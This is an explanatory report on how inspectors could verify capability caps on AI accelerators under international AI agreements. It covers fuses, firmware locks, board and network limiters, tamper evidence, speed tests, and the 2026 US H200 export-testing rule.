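# Physical inspection and tamper evidence for capability-capped AI accelerators

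## What a capability cap is and what inspectors must confirm

A capability cap is a deliberate limit on what an AI chip can do. Proposals for international AI agreements usually limit communication, so that the chip computes at full speed but exchanges data with other chips too slowly for thousands of them to train one large AI model together. Caps interest treaty designers because some computers, especially military and intelligence ones, hold secrets that their owners will not show to foreign monitors. Other states have less need to know what such a computer is doing if it cannot take part in a large training run, but they do need to know that the cap is real and has not been removed. Physical inspection is the most direct way to check. As of December 2026, no agreement provides for such inspections. The methods would come from chip security and nuclear arms control, and most have not been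 seriously tested on AI chips.

### From chip to cluster

Accelerators are processors specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). An accelerator usually sits on a board with its own fast memory beside it. A server holds several accelerators, an ordinary processor (CPU) that manages them, and network cards that connect it to other machines. Many servers joined by network switches make a cluster. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one design in detail, Nvidia's NVL72 rack. Each server tray holds four accelerators, two CPUs and four network cards. A private network called NVLink joins all 72 accelerators in the rack, and the network cards connect the rack to others.

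Interconnect refers to the links that carry data between accelerators, inside a server or between servers. These links get slower as data travels further from the chip. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's H100 accelerator moves about 3 terabytes a second to and from its own memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, the general-purpose connection that leads to the wider network.

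Training depends heavily on these links. A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in small steps. At each step the machines compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment for every weight. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains that a large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across many chips, which have to combine results after every step. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on 16,000 H100s. Inference, or running a finished model, needs far less traffic between chips.

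### The fixed set

The best-known design for a cap uses that difference. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (January 2024), Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed the "fixed set", a group of accelerators that communicate quickly with one another and only slowly with anything else. Their aim was to exempt some chips that would otherwise fall under US export controls. Shavit had suggested something similar in a footnote the year before. Chips for education or small-scale research might escape monitoring if their connections to each other ruled out large-scale training, but Shavit did not say how anyone would confirm those connections afterwards.

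Later papers give figures for the design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a hypothetical pod of 128 chips with fast internal links and an external link with enough bandwidth for text but too little for gradients. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) draws on those calculations and suggests that the external link might have to be as slow as 1 megabit per second to remain effective as distributed training improves.

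By a rough calculation, one full set of gradients for a model of Llama 3's size, at two bytes per weight, comes to 810 gigabytes. Sending it out of the pod at 1 megabit a second would take 75 days, and training produces a new set at every step. The same link could carry roughly 30,000 word fragments of text every second, which is plenty for answering questions. Developers can compress gradients and exchange them less often, so the link would restrict training much less than these figures suggest. Loading the finished model into the pod over that link would also take 75 days. Harack and colleagues accept that the host, meaning the state or organisation that owns the inspected hardware, would need some other way to load models. Inspectors would then have to worry about the loading port being used to bypass the link's limit.

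### Why a state might accept one

Monitoring a workload reveals information about it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that computing hardware is already a major target for espionage, and that monitoring devices on military chips could give spies another point of access. Harack and colleagues doubt that militaries would tolerate even precise reporting of their AI chips' locations.

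A cap may be better for a military than the alternatives. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), allows sensitive facilities to have more automated verification and less physical access for foreign inspectors. But if verification cannot give enough assurance about what the hardware is doing, the owner must switch it off. Under such terms, a military would have to choose between revealing what its hardware is doing and shutting it down. A cap offers a third option. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could check a cap through physical access and hardware monitoring, without seeing any code. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposed a similar arrangement for weapons, in which inspectors would examine only the subsystems that determine whether the weapon complies and leave the secret ones closed.

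The host gives up large-scale training on the capped machines and lets foreigners examine them. The other parties must accept that a capped machine can still run any model that fits on it, including one trained elsewhere in breach of the agreement. Caps therefore suit a treaty that limits large training runs, but do very little for one that limits how armies use AI.

### The four claims

Suppose a host declares 2,000 capped accelerators at a closed site. To accept the exemption, inspectors would have to satisfy themselves of four claims:

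1. Each device had the cap when the host installed it.
2. The device in the rack today is that same device.
3. Nothing on it has changed in the meantime.
4. No other route restores what the cap took away.

To check the original cap, inspectors can measure how fast a board exchanges data, trace its wiring, and request an attestation, which is a signed statement by the device about the firmware (the low-level software loaded at start-up) it is running. These checks can't rule out a dormant circuit that would switch the fast links back on. To do that, laboratories would have to take a few sampled chips apart and image them layer by layer.

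Confirming a chip's identity takes more than reading its serial number. Shavit's inspection procedure starts with that number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip, but a host with the manufacturer's help could put the same number on a different chip. Stronger checks use a fingerprint (a measurable irregularity left by manufacturing) or a tag that is difficult to copy. Inspectors also cannot forbid replacements, because hardware fails often. Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3's training, and confirmed hardware problems accounted for 78% of the unexpected ones. Inspectors therefore have to determine whether an unfamiliar board was installed as a repair or a substitution. O'Gara and colleagues identify the replacement of broken units as a particular difficulty for fixed sets.

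To show that a device has not changed, inspectors need a baseline record of its structure and behaviour from the first visit. They also need seals and closed housings to protect the device between visits. Firmware can change without leaving a physical mark, so it needs a separate check at each visit, such as a fresh attestation.

The remaining claim is about the chip's surroundings more than the chip, because a host may be able to send data around an intact cap. O'Gara and colleagues describe one such route, over PCIe to the CPU and from there to other accelerators, probably with a loss of performance. A host might also add a network card, since the NVL72's trays have eight PCIe slots for drives and Petrie and Aarne point out that some may be unused. Inspectors can check for these workarounds only by examining the whole server and its cabling, and then watching the room. Harack and colleagues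 think that a pod whose limit lies in the network equipment would be so easy to rewire that it would need comprehensive monitoring.

### Evidence and resistance

Tamper resistance makes interference difficult, while tamper evidence means that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure resistant if it raises the cost of an attack beyond some attackers' budgets, and evident if it stops nobody but lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply. Some devices also react to tampering, for example by erasing their cryptographic keys when someone opens the case.

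Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for verification, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. According to Shavit, specialists generally accept that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's built-in protections, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from a later examination. Shavit adds that a large training run needs many chips, and inspectors have to catch only one that has been tampered with.

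This reasoning assumes that the host must alter many devices, but whether it must depends on where the cap is placed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 accelerators. If every accelerator had its own cap, a host repeating the run would have to alter about that many. If the cap were at the edge of each 128-chip pod, altering sixteen network interfaces would connect the same number of chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that such connections could carry averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters and so make cheating much easier. With pod-level caps, inspectors would have to examine nearly every interface and would learn little from a small random sample of accelerators.

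The timing of inspections also matters. Mittelsteadt cites Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who considered verification effective if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time to respond. DeepSeek's training run lasted 56 days, so a host that broke the seals the day after an annual inspection could have a finished model about ten months before anyone saw the damage. A state that no longer minds exposure can proceed regardless. For promises about future use, Petrie and Aarne therefore want enclosures that permanently disable the accelerator when someone breaks in.

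### The adversary

How good the traces must be depends on who is trying to avoid leaving them. Inspectors usually assume a covert adversary, Shavit's term for a party that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. A state of this kind can spend heavily, and Petrie and Aarne think its covert operation could involve hundreds of people with specialised skills. For comparison, dozens of Volkswagen employees helped modify the company's cars to cheat emissions tests.

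The host also owns thousands of boards of the same design and can open, alter and reseal them in private until one passes every test it expects. Individual fingerprints help counter this because the practice boards carry different ones. Large-scale rework is plausible. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that reconfigured consumer graphics cards for AI use in data centres.

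The worst case is a host that colludes with the chip maker. The maker could write firmware with a hidden switch and sign it correctly, and attestation would show nothing wrong. Shavit raises this possibility in a footnote without resolving it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any verification that relies on on-chip features. Petrie and Aarne add that a state that helps design the protective hardware could plant a weakness in it, such as an enclosure that fails under one particular laser attack. They concede that confident protection against this may be very difficult. Inspectors facing such a host can place little trust in serial numbers, signatures and design files until they have compared them with physical chips they chose themselves.

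The need for secrecy constrains the host. Every extra participant is a possible whistleblower, foreign intelligence services are watching, and random inspections limit how many boards can be in the wrong condition at once. The host can report a few such boards as lost, but it would struggle to explain the loss of several hundred.

### What exists in late 2026

Capped accelerators exist, though nobody built them for inspection. Under US export controls, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, which has about half the NVLink bandwidth of the H100. A manufacturer can therefore ship a slower interconnect in quantity. But DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, so halving the interconnect speed does not prevent developers from training a strong model.

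Having foreign inspectors verify a fixed set is still only a proposal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight detailed schemes for international agreements, five of which include limits on bandwidth or latency. Scher and Thiergart thought that bandwidth limits would need only minor changes to existing technology, while most of the other mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research. The protective hardware is less advanced. Secure enclosures have guarded cryptographic processors for decades, but in June 2026 *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* still listed tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators among proposed solutions.

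### Chips that nobody declared

Inspecting declared boards cannot reveal chips that the host never declared. Baker and colleagues treat verifying that no hidden data centres exist as a separate problem from accounting for the use of known ones, and Shavit relies on tracking chips through the supply chain to address it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that detecting hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. They report figures from the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster the size of DeepSeek's would draw well under 10 megawatts.

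Caps on declared chips are useful even if other chips are hidden. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a violator who does forbidden research in small secret data centres, then wants a large, known cluster for training because training takes so much computing power. If its cap failed, an exempt military cluster would be the obvious choice, because nobody would be monitoring its workload.

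## How caps are built and what reversing them would change

A manufacturer can limit an accelerator's links in two basic ways. It can leave out the circuits or wires that a fast link needs, or it can include them and switch them off. To get around the first kind of cap, a host has to add hardware or send its data by another route. With the second kind, the fast link is still in the device, so a host can remove the cap by defeating whatever keeps the link switched off.

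Both kinds look the same from outside because data moves slowly either way. Even a status report from the device can mislead. According to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, each H100 has 18 NVLink connections. On the H100 cards that owners join in pairs with small bridges, only 12 of these carry data. Dell's *NVLInk Inactive and DCGMI Failure on NVIDIA H100NVL with Bridge* explains that the others are spares in case an active link fails. Early monitoring software reported the idle links as a fault, and Dell told customers to update the software and leave the hardware alone. An inspector who saw "inactive" on such a screen would know the link was idle but not whether it could start again.

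A cap can sit in fuses on the chip, in firmware, on the circuit board, or in network equipment outside the board.

### Fuses on the chip

A fuse on a chip is a tiny element that stores one bit. The manufacturer can set it only once, usually by passing a current that permanently changes the fuse's resistance. When the chip starts, its circuits read the fuses and configure the chip to match, for instance by leaving a link's transmitter off. Fuses let manufacturers sell one design as several products, and sell chips that have a faulty part.

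The fuse usually only records that the link should stay off, and something else on the chip has to act on that record. If fixed circuitry does this, the host would have to alter the silicon to turn the link on, which means opening the chip's package and working on structures billionths of a metre across. This is slow and would probably ruin some chips and leave marks that a laboratory could find. If firmware reads the fuse and controls which links start, the host could alter the firmware to start the link anyway. The fuse would stay as the maker set it, so a laboratory that imaged it would find nothing wrong. Inspectors therefore need to know what reads the fuse as well as how the maker set it.

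A simpler option for a host with spare uncapped chips is to replace the capped chip on the board with one of them. The swap would leave evidence in the solder and a fingerprint that no longer matched the baseline.

Disabled parts of ordinary processors can sometimes be turned back on. In 2009 AMD sold two-core and three-core versions of its Phenom II processor that were four-core chips with some cores switched off. Owners soon discovered that settings on some motherboards restored the missing cores. This failed on some processors, partly because AMD had disabled some of the cores for being defective. Unlocking did not physically change the processor, so anyone checking for it would have had to look at the motherboard's settings or count the cores in operation.

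### The A800 and H800

The best-known capped accelerators are the ones Nvidia made for China. The US export rules of October 2022 used interconnect speed as one of their criteria and set the threshold at 600 gigabytes a second, the exact speed of Nvidia's A100. The following month Nvidia began selling the A800, whose interconnect runs at 400. Lenovo's product guide *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists the speed of NVLink, Nvidia's interconnect, as the only difference between the two chips. The H800 followed in 2023. Lenovo lists two differences from the H100: NVLink runs at 400 gigabytes a second, and 64-bit arithmetic is much slower, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for AI.

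In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), who use the H800, also put its NVLink speed at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. An early press report, Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*, suggested about 300 and said that Nvidia had declined to disclose the exact differences between the chips.

Nvidia does not appear to have published how it enforced the limits. Each NVLink on the A100 and H100 carries 50 gigabytes a second, counting both directions, so eight links would provide 400. The A100 has 12 links and the H100 has 18. In a guide to its Fabric Manager software that it has since updated, NVIDIA (2019) tells administrators to set up H800 servers like H100 servers and warns only that the number of NVLinks might differ. This suggests that whole links are out of use and the rest run at full speed.

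It is unclear what keeps those links off. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the US limit, which suggests that the cap is not an ordinary software setting. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* guessed that it was a lock like the one Nvidia had used against cryptocurrency mining. Inspectors checking an H800 under a treaty would need a definite answer from Nvidia, because they would look for different traces depending on whether fuses, firmware or the board's wiring held the links off.

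The export cap also slowed the wrong links for a treaty on large training runs, because it limited NVLink inside each server but not the network cards between servers. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek made up for the slower NVLink by fitting each server with eight network cards of 400 gigabits a second, which gave each of its eight accelerators about 50 gigabytes a second in each direction to the rest of the cluster. A fixed set needs the reverse, with fast links inside the group and very slow links out of it. DeepSeek's success with the H800 is therefore weak evidence against a strict limit at the edge of a pod. The 400 gigabytes a second that the H800 kept over NVLink is about three million times the 1 megabit a second proposed for such a pod.

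Slow links between accelerators also hamper uses that a treaty would allow. Zhao and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3 could generate at most about 67 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user when spread over accelerators joined by 400-gigabit network cards, and at most about 1,200 with the faster links of a 72-accelerator rack. Both numbers are theoretical, but a military that wants capped machines for running large models would have good reason to prefer a pod with fast internal links and limited bandwidth to the outside over a group of individually slowed chips.

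In October 2023, after a year of using interconnect as a criterion, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS, removed it and added a threshold for "performance density", or computing performance relative to chip area. CRN's *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version Of Banned-In-China A800* reported that the new rule effectively ended sales of both chips to China. Lenovo withdrew its versions the same month.

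### Limits held in firmware

A firmware lock leaves every circuit intact and limits the link through start-up code or stored settings. It is cheap, and a maker may be able to add it to chips already in use. To undo it, the host has to load different firmware or change the settings. The usual defence is secure boot, in which a device starts only firmware the maker has signed. Altering the firmware leaves no mark on the board, and the host could restore the approved version before inspectors arrived.

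Looking at the hardware helps very little here, because identical parts can do different jobs. On Nvidia's B200 boards, the chip that manages the NVLink switches is the same as the one on the company's ordinary network cards. According to Nvidia, the two differ only in identifying data that the factory writes. Nvidia's software alone can also limit communication. The administrator of a shared server can divide its accelerators into partitions, and only accelerators in the same partition can exchange data over NVLink. This limit works on real accelerators, but the host's administrator can change it, so it would be useless as a treaty cap.

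O'Gara and colleagues describe a stronger version they call an adjustable cap. Each accelerator would have a cryptographic identity, check the identity of every chip it connected to, and communicate with no more than a set number of them. A regulator could raise or lower that number. Replacing a broken chip would probably be easier than in a fixed set, whose membership is meant to be permanent. But an attacker who could forge the regulator's instruction could raise the cap without touching a board. O'Gara and colleagues consider it an open research question whether makers can allow remote changes without creating this vulnerability.

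Firmware also has trouble measuring what it is supposed to limit. A network card or switch receives information only about the devices directly connected to it, so it can't measure the size of the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic between accelerators, so that whoever controlled the keys could control which chips communicate. The H100 has encryption circuits for its PCIe connection but would need them for NVLink too.

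Nvidia's mining limiter is a well-documented case of a software-based lock failing. Nvidia introduced it in February 2021 on the RTX 3060, a gaming card, to make the card less attractive to people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and extended it to other RTX 30 cards that May. The driver, the software that operates the card, detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. Nvidia said that a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit, but in March 2021 it mistakenly released a developer driver that removed the limit in some configurations. Independent programmers later recovered part of the lost speed. In May 2022 a popular mining program, which anyone could download, restored all of it without changing the card's appearance.

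The limiter's task was harder than a link cap's would be, because it had to detect one kind of calculation and slow only that, while a link cap can slow all traffic. The episode is still a bad sign for firmware locks in general, because a single mistake by the manufacturer can undo the lock across a whole product line.

### Boards built without the parts

A manufacturer can also leave parts off the circuit board, such as the copper traces that carry a link, the connector at its end, or some of the memory chips. The accelerator may be fully capable, but its fast links are not connected to anything. To undo this kind of cap, the host has to add the missing parts or move the chip to another board. Comparing the board with a reference sample should reveal either change through extra components, fresh solder or a different layout.

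Nvidia's ordinary products include something similar. In the A100 generation, owners could join two eight-accelerator boards over NVLink to make a group of sixteen. Nvidia says the equivalent H100 board does not support this. Yet Lockwood notes that the H100 generation's switch chips can work with external connectors and have 64 ports each. Eight accelerators occupy 32 or 40 ports on each switch, leaving at least 24 unused. Nvidia did not design the board for arms control, but a capped board could also have a capable switch chip whose spare ports have no external connection. Inspectors would then have to check that nobody had added such a connection.

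Leaving out a part gives inspectors little assurance if the part is easy to plug in. On accelerators sold as PCIe cards, NVLink runs through small bridges between neighbouring cards, and Lenovo sells these bridges separately. Removing them cuts the link, and refitting them restores it without leaving any sign. For inspectors to rely on the cap, the cards would also have to be built without the connector, and preferably without the traces behind it.

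Workshops have also shown that rebuilding boards is practical on a commercial scale. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, came with 24 gigabytes of memory. By 2025, workshops in China were selling rebuilt cards with 48 gigabytes for AI work, and buyers used them successfully. Nvidia chose the smaller memory as a product decision and did not protect it as a treaty cap would be protected, so the case is better evidence of the skill and capacity available than of how long a deliberate cap would survive. Unlike the mining program, this method required physical work on each card, and an inspector could identify a converted card by removing the cooler and comparing the card with an original.

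### Limiters outside the board

The remaining option is to leave the accelerators unmodified and restrict the network equipment around them. Scher and Thiergart propose this for their pods of about 128 chips, largely because it would work with hardware already in use. A network device would have a physical switch with two positions, one allowing about 1 megabit a second and the other a normal speed such as 400 gigabits a second. Inspectors could see the switch's position in person or on camera. The host could use the fast position at agreed times, perhaps once every 48 hours, to load a new model. Nobody appears to have built this device.

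Scher and Thiergart based their figure of 1 megabit on a calculation for Llama 3. Conventional training would require each pod to send and receive a full set of gradients about every six seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second each way. Answering text questions would need only about 85 kilobytes a second. They estimated from published experiments that exchanging gradients less often and compressing them could each reduce training traffic a hundredfold, which would bring the requirement down to about 13 megabytes a second. They then set the limit roughly a hundred times lower, at 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) a second, to make even this kind of training impractically slow. This limit is only about one and a half times what the pod needs for text.

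They also considered a host that puts successive layers of one model in different pods, so that the pods exchange intermediate results instead of gradients. Under the limit, such a system would process about 12 tokens a second. Even if it were 100 times faster, it would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama 3's training.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the underlying idea on real accelerators in a project that Scher supervised. They connected two servers, each with two A100s, over an ordinary 100-gigabit network link. Software on each server measured the traffic between them. Traffic averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second during training runs on two small language models and about 10 kilobytes a second during text inference. Image generation peaked near 700 kilobytes a second, still under the proposed limit of 1 megabyte a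 second. Loading a model exceeded the limit, so a working system would need an exception for it.

The two researchers then tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method designed for slow connections. The two servers each trained alone for 500 steps before exchanging results. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. The monitor detected these bursts, which were far above anything inference produced.

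Detecting a run is easier than preventing one, and the experiment mostly measured traffic without restricting it. With a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second, sending DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take roughly 28 hours, while the conventional run moved its 10 terabytes in about an hour and a half. The limit would therefore have slowed this small run perhaps twentyfold. Scher and Thiergart wanted a hundredfold slowdown, and the gap is partly because their limit was eight times stricter, at 1 megabit a second.

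The same limit would not suit a larger pod either. If 128 accelerators generated images at the rate of these four, they would need more than 20 megabytes a second, which is enough for the low-traffic training that Scher and Thiergart were trying to rule out. Faster chips cause a similar problem even with text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a current group of 72 accelerators running a large model could need about 1.4 megabytes a second. Negotiators would have to set the limit for a particular pod and purpose, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that many pods might have to handle text only.

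The prototype's main weakness is that it runs on the host's machines, so the host controls everything it reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this software-only version "trivially spoofable". It also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so short bursts could go undetected until total hourly traffic set off a separate alarm. They mention a parallel prototype by Amodo that limits a server tray's bandwidth with a data processing unit, a programmable network card with its own processor. Such hardware would be harder to spoof if it were under the inspectors' seal.

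A limiter would still fail if data could go around it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, sets the same condition for taps, which copy traffic for inspectors instead of limiting it. Everything entering or leaving the monitored machines must pass through at least one tap. Data centres often have separate networks for computation, storage and management, and these sometimes share switches. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor did not cover the management network. Scher and Thiergart also worry about hidden radios, and suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals. Inside a rack, a limiter might have to be part of the NVLink switch, and Cankaya points out that nobody can modify such proprietary chips without the vendor's help.

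New training methods could weaken the limit without anyone touching the equipment. In reinforcement learning, a model generates large amounts of text and learns from the results, so most of the computation is inference, which the limit allows. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a bandwidth limit would prevent this kind of training. Scher and Thiergart raise the same concern about models that learn from text written by other models.

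An external limiter is also the easiest cap to reverse. The host only has to flip a switch or move a cable, and if it puts everything back, an inspector who arrives later may find nothing. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on cameras and seals that record events between visits. Scher and Thiergart accept that a cap meant to last decades would need something more permanent, but they also see a benefit in the flexibility, because states could lift the limit if large training runs became safe, and a state could easily leave the treaty.

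### Traces and checks

A host can also defeat any cap on a chip or board by swapping in an uncapped device, so the checks below assume that inspectors have counted the devices and confirmed their identities.

| Construction | Trace left by undoing it | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Fuse read by fixed circuitry | Opened package and altered silicon | Speed test on many devices; laboratory imaging of a few |
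| Fuse read by firmware | None on the fuse; changed firmware, unless the host restores it | Firmware check as well as imaging; design documents showing what reads the fuse |
| Firmware lock | No physical trace; changed code or settings, unless the host restores them | Fresh attestation and speed test at each visit |
| Board without traces, connectors or memory | Added parts, new solder or a different board | Visual and X-ray comparison with a reference sample |
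| Board with only a removable bridge missing | None once the host takes the bridge out again | Require a board without the connector; otherwise seal it |
| Limiter in a switch or network card | Moved switch or cable, broken seal or changed settings; possibly nothing after the host restores them | Sealed equipment, continuous cameras, a full cable survey and a traffic test |
| Monitoring software on the host's machines | Possibly none, since the host controls the records | Independent measurement on hardware the host does not control |

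## Testing a board's speed and wiring without its workload

Inspectors can learn a lot about an accelerator board without seeing what its owner uses it for. The host takes the board out of service and clears its memory. The inspectors then run their own programs on it, X-ray it and measure its wiring. Data-centre engineers and board manufacturers already do most of this to find faulty parts. Inspectors need to find out whether a board could ever work better than it should, which is much harder than finding a fault.

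### Measuring speed

To measure the arithmetic rate, inspectors would time the accelerator as it multiplies large matrices (grids of numbers), which is most of what a neural network does. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations, so inspectors know the amount of work beforehand. With 16,384 rows, that is 8.8 trillion operations, or about 9 milliseconds on an H100 at its rated speed for 16-bit numbers. To measure memory bandwidth, inspectors would time the accelerator as it copies blocks of data too large for the chip's small caches, then divide the amount moved by the time.

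Links need more care because a link test involves two devices. If both are capped, the test measures only the slower one, so inspectors should bring an uncapped device to connect to. They would test PCIe as well as the fast links, each link alone and then all of them together. They would also send short bursts, since a limiter that averaged traffic over a minute could let a burst through at full speed. Under a strict cap, such as the 1 megabit a second proposed for a pod, transferring a megabyte takes eight seconds and a gigabyte more than two hours.

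Boards of the same model don't all run at the same speed. Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, ran the same programs on GPUs at five large computing centres and found that performance varied by 8% on average among GPUs of the same model within a cluster. Inspectors would have to allow for this variation if a treaty capped arithmetic speed, but it hardly matters for a cap that slows a link by a factor of thousands.

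A benchmark result is only a lower bound on what a board can do. A link that carries 400 gigabytes a second in a test may be able to carry more. Because a cap is a claim about the upper bound, speed tests are good at exposing a broken cap but poor at confirming a sound one. A pass is the weakest evidence when the cap is only a firmware lock.

### Devices that recognise a test

A board might also detect that it is being tested and perform differently. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and the engine's running time to detect when a car was on a test stand, and ran the full emission controls only then. On the road, the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

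Graphics processors have a similar history. In 2003 the benchmark company Futuremark found that Nvidia's driver recognised parts of its 3DMark03 test and took shortcuts. After Futuremark altered the test to prevent this, one Nvidia card's score fell by 24%. The two companies later agreed to call the shortcuts an optimisation for one application. Nvidia wanted to raise its score, but a host could use the same method to lower a capped board's score. Nvidia's mining limiter is a closer parallel because it slowed one kind of calculation and left others alone.

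Inspectors can make the test harder to recognize by changing it every time. For example, they could train a small language model of randomly chosen size across several boards, so that the test resembles the use the treaty forbids. If the limiter relaxed whenever it detected training, inspectors would see the fast traffic.

These tests would not reveal a chip that keeps its fast links off until it receives a secret signal. If the signal were a particular 64-bit number, inspectors who tried a billion numbers a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. A laboratory would have to take a sampled chip apart to find the circuit that waits for the signal.

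Researchers exposed Volkswagen's software by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for an accelerator would be to watch it during normal work, which the host wants to avoid. A traffic meter on a pod's outgoing link would reveal less, but it would monitor the site rather than test the board.

### The US testing rule of January 2026

The closest precedent for such tests is an American export rule. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set the conditions and took effect on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence for such chips. Under the rule it considers each application on its merits, provided that the chip is below two performance limits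 and an independent laboratory has reviewed every shipment.

The laboratory has to check four quantities. The H200 figures below follow from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Quantity | What counts towards it | Limit in the rule | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | Trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits | Below 21,000 | About 15,800 |
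| Total DRAM bandwidth | Traffic between the chip and its memory chips | Below 6,500 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Traffic in both directions over all other inputs and outputs, including PCIe, but excluding links to chips in the same package | None | About 1,030 GB/s |
| Copackaged DRAM capacity | Memory in the same package as the chip | None | 141 GB |

The exporter declares all four in its application, along with peak power consumption, and must explain any change in the model's specifications since launch. The laboratory then certifies that the chips are at or below the declared figures, and the exporter sends the certificate to BIS before the shipment leaves the United States. Among the other conditions, exports to China may not exceed half of the processing power that the maker has shipped to American customers in the same product, and military users may not receive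 the chips or use them remotely.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. The laboratory may not own a stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason. An exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until the exporter names a qualified replacement.

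In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets the laboratory choose and test a representative sample from each batch instead of testing every chip. A treaty would need the same provision, because an exporter that chose the sample could pick compliant chips. But the provision is missing from the binding text, and BIS sets no sample size, permitted error rate or test procedure. The exporter also selects and pays the laboratory, and foreign inspectors would be unlikely to accept that arrangement from a host.

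The rule's definition of interconnect bandwidth is its most useful part for a treaty on interconnect caps. It counts every route off the package, so a maker could not comply by moving traffic from NVLink to PCIe. But it adds all the routes together, while a fixed set needs separate figures for internal and external links. It also ignores links between chips in the same package, and makers increasingly build large accelerators from several chips. The rule sets no limit on the total, and a laboratory compares the interconnect only with what the exporter declared.

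The rule requires one round of testing before export and none afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promises to routinely confirm relevant parts of the exporter's certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", which could include later tests but does not require them. The laboratory does not have to record firmware versions or fingerprints that would help a later inspector recognise the same chips. These gaps matter little for the H200, which has no interconnect cap for a buyer to remove. If the same procedure applied to a chip with a firmware lock, the buyer could remove the lock on arrival, and the certificate would still accurately describe the chip as it left the laboratory. A BIS press release describes the testing as a check of "performance and security", but the rule lists no security test.

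The testing requirement was also a way to collect a tariff. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), sending the chips through an American laboratory, instead of straight from Taiwan to China, allowed the United States to charge a 25% tariff on them.

### What has happened since

For months there was little to test. A Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By mid-May the US had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy them, but TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported no deliveries. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to AsiaOne's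 *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reported that H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to 26 July.

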